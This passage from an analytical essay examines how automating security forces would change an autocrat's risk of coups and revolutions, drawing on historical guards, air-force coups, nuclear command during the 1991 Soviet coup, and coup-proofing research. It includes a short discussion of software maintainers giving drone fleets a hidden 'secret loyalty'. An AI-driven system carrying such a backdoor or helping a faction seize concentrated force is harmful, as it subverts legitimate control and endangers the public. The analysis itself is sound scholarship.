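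A ruler's spending on automation is a poor measure of *a*, because it would include cameras, drones and the engineers' salaries. McMahon and Slantchev make a similar complaint about research that uses military spending to measure an army's strength. Military spending includes wages and pensions, which make soldiers more content, as well as weapons, which make them more capable, and contentment and capability should affect coups differently.

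### What the total leaves out

Adding the two risks together assumes that a coup and a revolution are equally bad for the ruler, but he may fear one more than the other. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about a third of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved overt violence, so a ruler's fate varies a good deal. After Ben Ali overthrew him in a coup, Bourguiba lived under guard in Tunisia until he died of old age, whereas a firing squad shot Ceauşescu within days of the revolt against him. But soldiers killed Liberia's president William Tolbert in the coup of 1980, and Ben Ali escaped a revolt into comfortable exile.

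If a ruler thinks falling to a revolution is twice as bad as falling to a coup, the best share to automate in the original example rises from one half to all. If he thinks it is half as bad, the best share falls to a quarter. The people around him may prefer a different share. Most ministers and officers can hope to keep their jobs after a coup, but they may lose everything in a revolution. They could therefore favour automation that protects the regime from revolution even if it raises the ruler's total risk of being overthrown.

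The public also has an interest in how a ruler falls, since a coup does not always lead to another dictatorship. Goemans and Marinov, in *Electoral Reversals*, contrast Mali's officers, who overthrew Moussa Traoré and then gave up power in competitive elections, with the Greek colonels, who held on until a failed foreign intervention brought them close to war with Turkey. A coup that succeeds because of machines may be more likely to produce another dictatorship, because the winner inherits a force that needs little help from the public to suppress it.

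A ruler can also lose a lot without losing office. Cuba's president after Gómez stayed in office by accepting what the army wanted, and the example above would count him as safe. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models security agents who use their political influence to take some of the benefits of power from the ruler. Controllers could do this too, but so do human armies. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* explains that a regime which relies on soldiers for repression has to give them high wages and policy concessions. A ruler might reasonably accept a slightly higher chance of falling if machines let him stop providing both.

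### Misjudging the risks

A ruler has to choose *a* without knowing the coefficients. Suppose he believes the coefficient on *a*² is 0.06 and automates half his force. If it is really 0.20, his yearly risk is 10 percent, and he would have been safer with no machines. If it is really 0.02, his risk is 5.5 percent, and he could have lowered it to 4 percent by automating more. With these figures, underestimating the risk from the controllers hurts him more than overestimating it.

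The ruler is also likely to make the more harmful mistake, which is to underestimate the risk of a coup. Crowds are visible and he will remember the last one, but plotters who succeed do so without his noticing. Much of what he knows about the danger from the machines comes from the engineers who run them and the companies that sell them, who have little reason to exaggerate it.

A ruler's risk depends on how harshly he uses the machines as well as how many he has. Christian Davenport and two colleagues studied 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006. According to Inkstick Media, they found that leaders who repressed a challenge less than people expected were more vulnerable to coups, and those who repressed it far more than expected were more vulnerable to revolution. Machines would make a violent overreaction easier to order. If they can then beat the larger crowd it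 brings out, the ruler may not mind. If they can't, as might well be true of a force only a quarter automated, his risk of mass defection could rise with *a* instead of falling.

### When a foreign rival forces the choice

A ruler whose neighbour is building a machine army may have to build one too, even if it makes him less safe at home. Against domestic threats alone, the ruler with a coefficient of 0.20 should automate only 15 percent of his force. If he would also have a 5 percent chance each year of losing power in a war without machines, and that risk falls in proportion to the share he automates, his best share rises to about 28 percent. His yearly coup risk then rises from about 2.5 to 3.5 percent, but his total risk of losing power is lower than if he had stayed at 15 percent.

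Under McMahon and Slantchev's theory, the war itself may protect him for a while. They explain that Saddam Hussein could relax his restrictions on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran because the army was fighting for the survival of the state. They also cite two studies, by Piplani and Talmadge and by Arbatli and Arbatli, which found fewer coups during wars and international crises. Those findings fit their theory, but another possible explanation is that an army at the front has fewer chances to march on the capital. If that is the reason, war would give less protection to a ruler with machines, because the people who direct them may be in the capital throughout.

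The protection would also end with the war, even though the machines would remain. In the worked example, a general of strength 4 was loyal when the threat was 4 and rebelled when it was 1. A ruler who makes peace therefore has to reduce the general's force quickly, perhaps before he can be sure that his neighbour is disarming too.

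## Earlier forces that a few people could control

No autocrat has yet relied mainly on machines to hold his capital, but many have relied on a force that a small group could turn against them. Palace guards, air forces and nuclear arsenals each resemble a partly automated force in some ways. Rulers recruited guards in order to depend on a smaller group of people they had chosen themselves. Aircraft gave a handful of pilots more firepower than a brigade. Governments with nuclear weapons thought hard about how to keep them usable without letting one person use them alone.

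### Guards who could choose the ruler

Most of the Roman army was stationed on distant frontiers, while the Praetorian Guard protected the emperor in the capital. Emperors usually gave command of the Guard to men below the rank of senator, who seemed less likely to want the throne. On 28 March 193, a few hundred guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline them. The Guard then took bids for the throne at its camp. Pertinax's father-in-law offered 20,000 sesterces per man, and a rich senator, Didius Julianus, won with 25,000, which was several years' pay.

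Julianus ruled for 66 days. Septimius Severus, a governor on the Danube, marched on Rome with his legions, and the Guard abandoned the emperor it had installed. Severus then summoned the guardsmen to parade unarmed, surrounded them with his own troops and dismissed them all. The Guard could decide who became emperor in Rome, but it had perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 men against the frontier armies' hundreds of thousands. The controllers of a machine force that covered only the capital would be in a similar position while large human units remained in the provinces.

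If the Guard had 5,000 men, Julianus's bid came to 125 million sesterces. If the Guard had instead consisted of machines run by 50 people, the same sum would have given each of them 2.5 million, a hundred times what he had promised each guardsman. A rival could tempt each controller with a fortune, but so could the ruler, who usually has the treasury.

Egypt's slave soldiers held on to power for much longer. Muslim rulers bought *mamluks* as boys or young men and trained them as cavalry. In the thirteenth century they were mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The mamluks had no relatives in the country and owed their careers to their master. In 1239, before As-Salih Ayyub became sultan of Egypt, most of his troops deserted him, and his mamluks were among the few who stayed. Once in power he bought many more, and they served him until he died of illness in 1249, during a French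 invasion. His son Turanshah began to favour his own followers over the mamluks, and in May 1250 the mamluks killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

This fits the exchange argument better than the Roman case does. After suffering a mass defection, as-Salih turned to a narrower force, which never betrayed him but ended his dynasty. The mamluks were loyal to the man who had bought them, and his heir could not inherit that loyalty. They were also more secure than the Praetorians, because no larger army in Egypt could march on Cairo and dismiss them. But their own sultans were not very secure. Reigns averaged little more than five years, with roughly fifty in 267 years, and a new sultan typically promoted his own mamluks over his predecessor's.

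The janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' infantry, show what can happen when a ruler tries to stop depending on a guard. Sultans originally took them as boys from Christian families, mainly in the Balkans, and converted them to Islam. By 1622 many had families and trades in Istanbul. Osman II, who was 17, blamed them for a disappointing campaign against Poland, and word spread that his planned pilgrimage to Mecca was a cover for recruiting a new army in Anatolia and Syria. In May 1622 the janissaries and some of the cavalry revolted, put Osman's uncle back on the throne and killed Osman.

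Historians debate what Osman was planning, but believing the rumour was enough to make the janissaries revolt. Their revolt fits Svolik's observation that soldiers try to keep a privileged position once they have won it. The corps survived until 1826, when Mahmud II, who had spent years securing the loyalty of his artillery, used it to shell the janissaries' barracks. He relied on a smaller, better-equipped force to escape the old guard, and a ruler who automates internal security is trying to do roughly the same.

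Guardsmen could hold a street, guard a prisoner and, in Egypt, govern a province, whereas most people who control automated forces could not do these things without the machines. Because guards did the enforcing themselves, they could desert a ruler as well as rebel against him. The Praetorians killed one emperor and abandoned his successor, Julianus, within ten weeks. If Julianus had relied on machines, he would have kept his forces as long as their controllers stayed with him.

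### Slave soldiers and the length of reigns

Three famous revolts cannot show whether narrow forces made rulers less secure in general, because guards who stayed loyal attract less attention. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) offers broader evidence by comparing how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns in the two regions were about equally long in the eighth century, but European kings later came to rule longer than Muslim sultans. The gap opened sometime after the tenth century began, according to the political economy blog Broadstreet, and came partly from a lower risk of overthrow in Europe.

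Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap to how rulers raised their armies. European kings collected too little tax to pay for an army and relied on landholders who brought their own horses, armour and men. These landholders were strong enough to resist the king, so he had to bargain with them and accept limits on his power. Nobles who had won privileges through this bargaining had more to lose from a rebellion. Muslim rulers bought mamluks instead, so they needed less from local notables and had less reason to bargain with them.

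On this account, a narrow force endangers a ruler because it might rebel and because it frees him from having to give other powerful people a stake in his survival. An autocrat with a machine army might stop sharing power with provincial governors and business leaders because he no longer needed them, leaving nobody outside the control room with much reason to save him.

The causal claim is much weaker than the finding about reigns. Western Europe and the Islamic world differed in many other ways, including how the throne passed from one ruler to the next. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They argue that a ruler without an heir cannot promise his supporters that anyone will reward them after his death, that an heir close to the ruler's own age may be too impatient to wait for the throne, and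 that a young son solves both problems.

| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects or selects | Brothers inherit in order of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed by domestic opponents | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |

These are simple averages, and some of the difference in reigns arose because eldest sons came to the throne younger, but the difference in depositions is still very large. Many Islamic dynasties had no firm rule in favour of the eldest son, so their sultans might have fallen more often whatever army they had. But, as Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge, inheritance by the eldest son became widespread only in the twelfth century, long after European reigns had begun to lengthen. It therefore could not have started the gap, though it could have widened it.

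The data on overthrow also depend on what counts as being deposed. For European monarchs, Blaydes and Chaney relied on a handbook of dynasties that does not count a murdered king as deposed. When Kokkonen and Sundell added murders and deaths in civil war, the share of monarchs counted as deposed rose from 8 to 16 percent among those who inherited as eldest sons, and from 21 to 49 percent among those chosen by an elite. How long a king reigned does not depend on such classifications, so the basic finding still holds.

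Historians have objected to the historical account behind the finding. Blaydes and Chaney treat Charlemagne's demand for troops from landholders as a turning point and say the stirrup made heavily armed horsemen decisive. Broadstreet points out that levies of this kind long predate Charlemagne, and that cavalry charges with the lance date from the late eleventh or early twelfth century. The charge would therefore have come too late to open the gap. Many medievalists also reject the word "feudalism". Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had invented much of the legal relationship between lords and vassals that the word describes. This would matter less if kings still had to bargain with armed landowners, regardless of their legal relationship.

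Rulers may also have bought slave soldiers because they were already insecure. As-Salih, for example, bought mamluks because other soldiers had deserted him. If this was common, these rulers' reigns would have been short even if the soldiers made them somewhat safer. Imperial China is another difficulty, because many of its emperors had long reigns without parliaments or an armed nobility to restrain them.

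### Foreign guards who stayed loyal

Some of history's most reliable guards were foreigners, like the mamluks. In 988, Vladimir, the prince of Kiev, sent about 6,000 warriors to the Byzantine emperor Basil II, who was fighting a revolt by his own generals. They became the core of the Varangian Guard, which later recruited Scandinavians and Englishmen. Over the next two centuries, generals and relatives overthrew many emperors, but the Varangians never took the throne for one of their own.

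In 1071 a court faction used the Varangians to force out the empress Eudokia, which suggests that they could be more loyal to whoever held the palace than to a particular person. Foreign birth did not guarantee loyalty. When the general Alexios Komnenos besieged Constantinople in 1081, he was advised that the Varangians on the walls would not betray the emperor, so he approached the commander of a German unit, who let his army in. Alexios's daughter Anna wrote this account decades later.

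The most plausible reason the Varangians did not behave like the mamluks is that they could not have governed. They were a few thousand outsiders in an empire with a large army, a Greek-speaking bureaucracy and powerful families. Egypt's mamluks commanded the strongest army in the country and lived off revenue from its land. Engineers resemble the Varangians in this respect. A general who controls the machines and already has followers in the government is more like a mamluk commander.

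Several Gulf monarchies still recruit police or soldiers abroad. Bahrain, whose Sunni royal family rules a Shia majority, has hired many of its police from Pakistan and other Arab countries. Around 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince reportedly agreed to pay about half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the American security firm Blackwater, for a battalion of foreign troops that could put down internal revolts.

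Police recruited from abroad, like machines, have no relatives among the protesters. Bahrain's security forces included such recruits when they suppressed mass protests in 2011, with Saudi and Emirati forces in the country to support the government. They did not defect in large numbers, and no coup followed. The strict version of the exchange argument, in which lowering the risk of mass defection always raises the risk of a coup, therefore looks wrong. But the royal family also keeps many senior posts for its own members, and its neighbours had promised to defend it, so foreign recruitment may explain only part of the outcome.

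Even completely loyal guards can be too few to protect a ruler. In August 1792, about 900 Swiss Guards defended Louis XVI's palace in Paris against a crowd that included thousands of armed men. About 600 of the guards died during the fighting or soon afterwards, and the monarchy fell. Automation could remove the main weakness of a small foreign guard, its size, by letting 900 loyal people operate several thousand machines. It would also give them more power to harm the ruler if they became disloyal.

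### Aircraft without an army

In modern times, combat aircraft have given a few people control of a great deal of firepower. On 16 August 1972, Moroccan fighter jets attacked the Boeing 727 that was bringing King Hassan II home from France. They hit it repeatedly but did not bring it down. By most accounts, somebody on board, perhaps Hassan himself, radioed that the king was dead or dying, and the pilots stopped firing. After the plane landed near Rabat, jets attacked the airport and then the palace, but Hassan survived. General Mohamed Oufkir, the defence minister, who probably organised the attack, died that night, officially by suicide.

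The attack nearly achieved the removal of the head of government that Luttwak's first rule requires. It failed partly because the pilots could not see whom they were shooting at and believed a false message. Even controllers who can distort what a ruler knows may be deceived about him.

On 1 August 1982, rebels in Kenya's air force, mostly junior airmen, seized air bases and the national radio station in Nairobi and announced that President Daniel arap Moi's government had fallen. They wanted to bomb the presidential residence and the headquarters of a loyal paramilitary force, but they could not fly the jets themselves, so they forced pilots to take off. The pilots, by their own later accounts, dropped their bombs in a forest near Mount Kenya. Army units retook the radio station and put down the revolt within a day or so. Moi disbanded the air force.

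The airmen had access to the aircraft but lacked the skill to use them, and the people with the skill quietly refused. A plotter who seizes a drone control centre may face the same difficulty, because he can threaten the operators but may not know enough to tell whether they are obeying him. Software that let him command the drones in plain language would remove this difficulty if it also accepted him as an authorised user.

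Hassan and Moi both survived mainly because their armies did not join the plotters. Jets can destroy a building, but they cannot occupy a ministry or arrest the people who work there. They have to land after an hour or two, and ground troops can be waiting at the base. Undecided commanders who see jets overhead still cannot tell who else has joined, and in 2016 the jets did not win over most of the Turkish army.

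Air power has helped plotters who already had other forces. In Chile in September 1973, jets bombed the presidential palace, but the army, navy and national police also took part in the coup. In Venezuela in November 1992, rebels held several air bases and bombed the presidential palace in Caracas. Much of the army stayed loyal, and so did two F-16 pilots, who shot down three rebel aircraft. A ruler may not need to control every machine if he keeps control of a few that can defeat the rest.

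Drones and ground robots would avoid some of the weaknesses of jets. Small drones can follow one person into a side street, and ground robots can stay on a bridge all night. Fleets can recharge in shifts so that some machines remain in place. They would still need bases, power and people to direct them. Morocco and Kenya are therefore fair evidence that firepower alone does not make undecided officers join a coup, but weaker evidence about whether machines could hold a capital.

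Statistical research has not settled how much the equipment itself affects the risk of a coup. Studies often use military spending per soldier and tend to find fewer coup attempts where it is higher, but this measure combines spending on weapons and wages, as McMahon and Slantchev complain. A better test would compare the number of aircraft or armoured vehicles per soldier while holding pay constant. Even that would not account for the difference between a tank, which needs a crew of three or four, and a system that lets one operator direct 50 machines.

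### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of enormous force controlled by very few people. Governments want the weapons always to work when the legitimate leader orders their use, and never to be usable without that order. These goals can conflict, because measures that make unauthorised use less likely can also block a genuine order. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the *always/never dilemma*.

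A *permissive action link* is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code, so a soldier who guards or even steals the weapon cannot simply set it off. A *two-person rule* forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon or carrying out a critical step unaided. Each person must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

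Suppose that three officials must consent to a launch. As invented figures, let each have a 10 percent chance of joining a plot and a 95 percent chance of being reached in time, independently of the others. The chance that all three would join a plot is only 0.1 percent, so requiring all three to consent makes misuse much less likely. But the chance of reaching all three in time is about 86 percent, so the country would be unable to respond about one time in seven.

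Military officers who fear a surprise attack tend to worry more about failing to respond than about an unauthorized launch. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command, later claimed that the Air Force had for years set the launch codes on its long-range missiles to zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the people the codes were meant to restrain had made them useless as a safeguard.

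An autocrat with a machine force would face a version of the same dilemma. If only he can authorise its use, plotters can leave it without a commander by isolating or killing him. If others can authorise its use in his absence, they may be able to use it against him. Isolation is a serious danger because plotters often begin by cutting the ruler off, as they did with Mikhail Gorbachev.

### The French device in the Sahara

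On 22 April 1961, Radio-Algiers announced that the army had seized Algeria and the Sahara. Four generals who opposed Algerian independence had rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle. The putsch lasted four days, according to the publisher's description of *The Algiers Putsch* (Vaïsse, 2021). On 25 April, the last full day of the putsch, French technicians carried out France's fourth nuclear test at a site in the Algerian desert.

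In the best-known version of the story, scientists rushed the explosion to keep the device from the rebels. Yves Rocard, a physicist in the French bomb programme, supported this account. The website Cockpit DZ quotes him as saying that the team ignored the weather and its own measurement needs because it wanted to rid the site of any atomic bomb and make it less interesting to the rebels. Staff had moved the device by night to a tower about fifty kilometres from the main base.

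Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) reports from a draft of research by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais that the plotters seemed uninterested in the nuclear device or unaware of its value. Preparations for a test had begun before they rebelled. De Gaulle also wanted to show his authority to the French public, the armed forces and the world, so he had reason to go ahead whether or not he feared a theft. An earlier account, from 1968, relied largely on one anonymous participant. It remains unclear to what extent fear of the rebels brought the test forward.

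The device might have helped the rebels bargain with Paris, but it probably would not have given them a weapon. It was a test assembly, and they would have needed a way to deliver it and people who knew how to make it work. It also would not have helped with their most urgent problem, which was that much of the army would not follow them. Conscripts across Algeria heard de Gaulle's 23 April appeal on transistor radios, and many refused to obey the rebel generals. A machine force that followed those generals could have spared them this mass defection.

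### Moscow in August 1991

The most detailed evidence about nuclear control during a coup comes from the Soviet Union, where senior officials, including the head of the KGB security service and the defence minister, tried to remove President Gorbachev while he was on holiday in Crimea. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony that prosecutors collected from the officers involved.

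The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had one of the three portable terminals for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, the officers who looked after Gorbachev's terminal lost their links to him and to Moscow. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* puts them in a building about 100 metres from his house. The KGB ran the communications and guarded the grounds. When the senior officer on duty asked a KGB general what was happening, the general told him it was none of his business. The officers' commander in Moscow heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable.

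Their colleagues were staying in a nearby resort without a telephone, radio or television. When they arrived for their shift the next morning, a border guard turned them away and gave them a transistor radio, on which they heard that Gorbachev was supposedly ill. By early afternoon, the duty officers had left with the president's terminal. They flew it to Moscow that evening with its memory erased.

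Gorbachev had thus lost his part in the launch system without anyone breaking a code. The other two terminals belonged to supporters of the coup. *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that American experts and a leading Soviet space scientist feared at the time that the plotters had all the launch codes. In the invented example above, three officials decided independently whether to join a plot, but in Moscow two of the three were on the same side and could isolate the third.

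The chiefs of the navy, the air force and the strategic rocket forces also had to approve an attack, according to a later report in the Los Angeles Times (1991). Blair told the paper that the three had agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. Tsypkin says that after the president's terminal disappeared, operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining terminals and kept Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom the plotters had put in Gorbachev's place, out of the command system. There is no evidence that Yanaev ever received a terminal.

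Accounts differ on how much of the arsenal still worked. The colonel in charge of the president's terminal testified that disconnecting it disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the defence industry, claimed that the General Staff could still retaliate without the president, and Blair reached a similar conclusion. These accounts could both be partly true if the system had one procedure for ordering a first strike and another for answering an attack. The officers' testimony calls for some caution, since they were talking to prosecutors and had good reason to stress how little they had helped the plotters.

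Tsypkin thinks the technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the arsenal. Blair agreed that there were strong barriers, but he found it unsettling that the crucial obstacle was the opposition of individual commanders. He seems right to worry, because the service chiefs doubted that the coup would succeed. If Yanaev had seemed likely to win, they might have joined him, as many officers do in a coup. On 2 September, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons during his three days of detention and was not reassured by the answer, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

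The KGB's control of the telephones may be the most important part of the story for an autocrat with a machine force, because authority over a weapon is of little use to a ruler whose orders cannot reach it. Later Russian leaders appear to have drawn this conclusion. Tsypkin found no sign that Boris Yeltsin or Vladimir Putin had changed the launch system's safeguards, but Yeltsin broke up the KGB and gave the leadership's bodyguards and communications to separate agencies. Putin returned several services to the KGB's main successor, the FSB, but as of 2004 he still kept his bodyguards, telephone lines and wartime bunkers outside its control.

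### Weapons that wait and machines that work

The fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon to carry out a coup is weak evidence that locks and shared authority would keep a machine force safe. Nuclear weapons are useless for policing, so plotters who want to control a capital have little reason to steal one. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had a large arsenal in 1964, but could not use it to stop his colleagues from removing him. Pakistan's generals used ordinary soldiers to overthrow Nawaz Sharif in 1999, the year after the country's first announced nuclear tests. Plotters would have a much stronger reason to steal a machine force that could clear the capital's streets.

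The machines would also be used every day, whereas a missile can stay locked for years without causing problems. Police drones might respond to hundreds of incidents in a week, and if each flight needed a code from the ruler's office, they would often arrive too late. Their commanders would then ask for standing permission to act, and a plotter who already had that permission would not need to break the lock. The machines would also need frequent software and hardware maintenance, so more people would have routine access to them than to a sealed warhead.

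A plot would be easier to hide in an automated security force, which works every day, than in a nuclear force. An order to launch a nuclear missile is so unusual that everyone who receives it has a reason to ask whether it is genuine. An order to send 200 drones to the government district might look like preparation for policing a demonstration, and officers might not learn its real purpose until the drones had surrounded the palace.

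Frequent use does help the ruler. A fault in a nuclear safeguard can go unnoticed for years because nobody tries to use the weapon, while many faults in machines that patrol every night show up quickly. The ruler could also see which commanders and operators obey routine orders. He would learn much less about how they would behave if someone asked them to choose a new ruler, because most would never have faced that choice.

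## How protection against coups changes when the force is made of machines

A ruler can see who obeys him today, but not who would desert him for a rival who looked likely to win. Coup-proofing means arranging his forces so that a few traitors cannot easily take over, even if he has not identified them. Many of these arrangements work by shaping what armed people expect to happen to them after a coup. Machines have no careers or families to worry about, so the ruler can shape only the expectations of the people who control them.

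### What coup-proofing has achieved with human forces

Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and half succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Yet Hafez al-Asad, who took power there in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, both still ruled in 1999 despite military defeats. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) attributes their survival, and that of the Saudi monarchy, to five measures. The rulers gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to relatives, tribesmen or co-religionists. They built a second army beside the regular one, and set several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. They also trained their regular officers well and funded all these measures.

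Quinlivan thinks that training potential plotters protected these rulers. A skilled officer who faces a second army calculates that he would need many units to beat it. He then has to recruit more accomplices and exchange more messages with them, so the security agencies have more chances to catch him.

Quinlivan chose rulers who had lasted, so his cases cannot show how often the same measures fail. The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested counterbalancing on a sample that includes failures. She used more than 2,200 sources to record who supervised, staffed and equipped the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) reports that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent. Attempts even become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force.

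To find out why coups fail, De Bruin also studied sixteen attempts, of which twelve failed. She found evidence that members of the rival force chose to resist because they expected a new regime to disband or demote them, and less evidence for the common explanation that plotters in a divided force cannot coordinate. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin says she cannot rule out reverse causation, since a ruler who expects a coup has a reason to create a new force.

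*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, also casts doubt on coup-proofing. It concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing gives a ruler more time in power, but his risk of a coup stays high even after many years.

*Dictators and their Secret Police* (Greitens, 2016) examines how coup-proofing affects the public. Greitens argues that a ruler has to choose between a secret police designed to control the population and one designed to protect him from his own elite. If he fears the elite, he divides the police into rival agencies and recruits from a narrow group he trusts. These agencies gather poorer intelligence and cannot identify the real dissidents, so they arrest or beat many other people instead. Their officers also gain more from escalating violence than from restraining it.

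Her evidence comes from three anticommunist dictatorships of the Cold War. Taiwan unified its agencies and widened their recruitment in the early 1950s, and state violence fell over the decade. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos divided his agencies, and violence rose. State violence in South Korea was higher under Park Chung-hee's divided agencies than under Chun Doo-hwan's unified ones. The Korean comparison needs some care, because soldiers killed well over a hundred people in the city of Gwangju in May 1980, while Chun was taking power.

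### Rival fleets with the same software

A ruler could imitate the second army by giving one drone fleet to the army, another to the police and a third to his bodyguards. Suppose each fleet's commander has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot, independently of the others (all figures here are invented). The plotters then have a one in a thousand chance of getting all three fleets. But if one team maintains the software for all three, and has a 2 percent chance of joining, their chance of being able to interfere with every fleet is about twenty times as high.

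A team that maintains software shared by every fleet might be able to give them all the same *secret loyalty*, meaning hidden obedience to someone other than their apparent master. Human forces rarely have this weakness. Even if two brigades draw ammunition from the same depot, nobody can change the loyalties of both overnight. Separate software for each fleet would reduce the danger, but it costs more, and few countries have enough engineers for three independent teams. Buying from two foreign suppliers helps less if both answer to the same government.

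De Bruin's explanation of why counterweights work also fits machines badly. Plotters cannot easily convince a presidential guard of 5,000 men who fear dismissal that their jobs are safe, but if a drone fleet with 50 controllers replaces the guard, they can make each controller a credible offer, perhaps with money in advance. The controllers also know that a new ruler will need them, so they may have less reason to resist a coup than the guardsmen did, even though their fleet is more powerful.

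Distance also protects the ruler less, because a change to the machines' software can reach every base at once. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army in military cities near the borders and placed units of the National Guard, its second army, between the army and the capital. Quinlivan adds that the kingdom often restricts fuel for its air force's training flights, which limits how far the aircraft can go. A ruler could likewise buy machines that lack the range to reach him from the frontier, but the software change would also reach the machines based near him.

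Building the fleet may be the most dangerous stage. De Bruin's results suggest that officers sometimes act before a new rival is strong enough to stop them, and an army losing money and its place near the palace to a drone force has the same motive. If her breakdown by type of force also applies to machines, a new surveillance agency would provoke more coup attempts than the same spending on machines for the riot police, but a single statistical comparison is weak evidence for this. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also stresses timing in its account of how dictators divide their forces without provoking retaliation. A ruler might do best to introduce the machines when his generals are least able to object, such as just after he has defeated a coup.

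### When the second army turns on its patron

Russia's Wagner Group shows what can happen when a ruler lets a parallel force grow and then tries to rein it in. The Kremlin seems to have tolerated Wagner mainly because it could fight abroad without official Russian involvement, and probably did not design it to stop coups. By 2023, however, Wagner had much of what Quinlivan expects of a second army, including heavy weapons and a leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, who did not answer to the defence ministry. It had no family or sectarian tie to Vladimir Putin. Its tie to him was mostly financial, and Putin later said the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles in a year.

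In June 2023, Russia's defence ministry told volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused. On 24 June, his column came within a few hundred kilometres of Moscow, and his men shot down several military aircraft on the way. He turned back that evening under a deal that the president of Belarus helped arrange, and died in a plane crash two months later. He had said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff rather than Putin, so the mutiny was an attempted insider coup only under a broad definition.

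In De Bruin's account, counterweight forces resist a coup because they expect the new regime to demote them. Wagner faced the same threat from the existing regime and rebelled against it. A ruler who wants to disband a machine guard should expect similar resistance from the people who control it, especially if they learn of his plan while they still have access to the machines.

Syria had a comparable crisis, but its ruler had more than one parallel force. Hafez al-Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, the largest force in Damascus. When Hafez fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. By Quinlivan's account, Hafez brought other loyal units into the capital in February 1984, and the two sides faced off for more than a month. The sheikhs of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's units. Rifaat backed down after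 the brothers met in person, and later went into exile in Geneva.

Rifaat's soldiers could go home if their sheikhs appealed to them, but he could have kept using machines as long as he kept their controllers. In Russia, the army and the National Guard hardly resisted Prigozhin, and few units joined him. Most of their commanders probably wanted to see who would win. A drone fleet run by people loyal to Putin might have attacked the column within the hour. If Prigozhin had controlled that fleet, it would have been a greater threat than his trucks were.

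### Relatives who can run the machines

Autocrats have often wanted to staff their forces with kinsmen or members of their own sect, but had too few of them. In Syria, the Alawite minority made up about 12 percent of the population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been about 14 for every 1,000 Syrians. A government that has to keep order by force may need 20 security personnel per 1,000 people, as in Northern Ireland. If machines let one person do the work of ten, 2 per 1,000 would be enough, and the ruler would need only about one in seven of these Alawite men.

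A ruler would find it harder to recruit engineers from his own tribe. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. In a country of 20 million, such a tribe would have 20,000 members, including roughly 2,800 men aged 20 to 39. If one in 200 of these men could maintain the machines (an invented rate), the tribe would supply 14 engineers. If the ruler needed 100, he would have to recruit most of them from outside the tribe. At the same rate, a community the size of Iraq's Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, would supply more than enough.

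A ruler could therefore probably find kinsmen to command and operate the machines, but few to maintain them. He could send his nephews abroad to study engineering, but that takes years and some may not return. He could also appoint a nephew to supervise the engineers, but a nephew who understood their work well enough to supervise it would be another person with access to the machines.

Mediocre subordinates can be safer for a ruler, and economists have explained this trade-off between loyalty and competence in two ways. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that a competent minister is dangerous because he can judge which plots will succeed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a plotter is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that with the minister's help a strong plotter wins 80 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent. Loyalty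 is worth 0.6 to the minister, a successful betrayal 1 and a failed one 0. A minister who can't tell whether a plotter is strong expects 0.45 from betrayal, so he stays loyal. One who can tell joins every strong plotter, because he expects 0.8 from doing so.

In a 2016 article on the same trade-off, Alexei Zakharov argues that competent subordinates work less hard to save the ruler because they have better prospects under the next regime than less competent ones do. Paine makes a similar argument about armies that have a future after the ruler falls.

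On Zakharov's account, a skilled engineer is more dangerous to the ruler because any government or company would hire him. Egorov and Sonin's account doesn't imply this for an ordinary engineer, since skill at repairing drones does not help anyone predict a coup. The head of the surveillance system is dangerous on both accounts, because he is easy to re-employ and may know better than anyone else in the country how strong a plot is.

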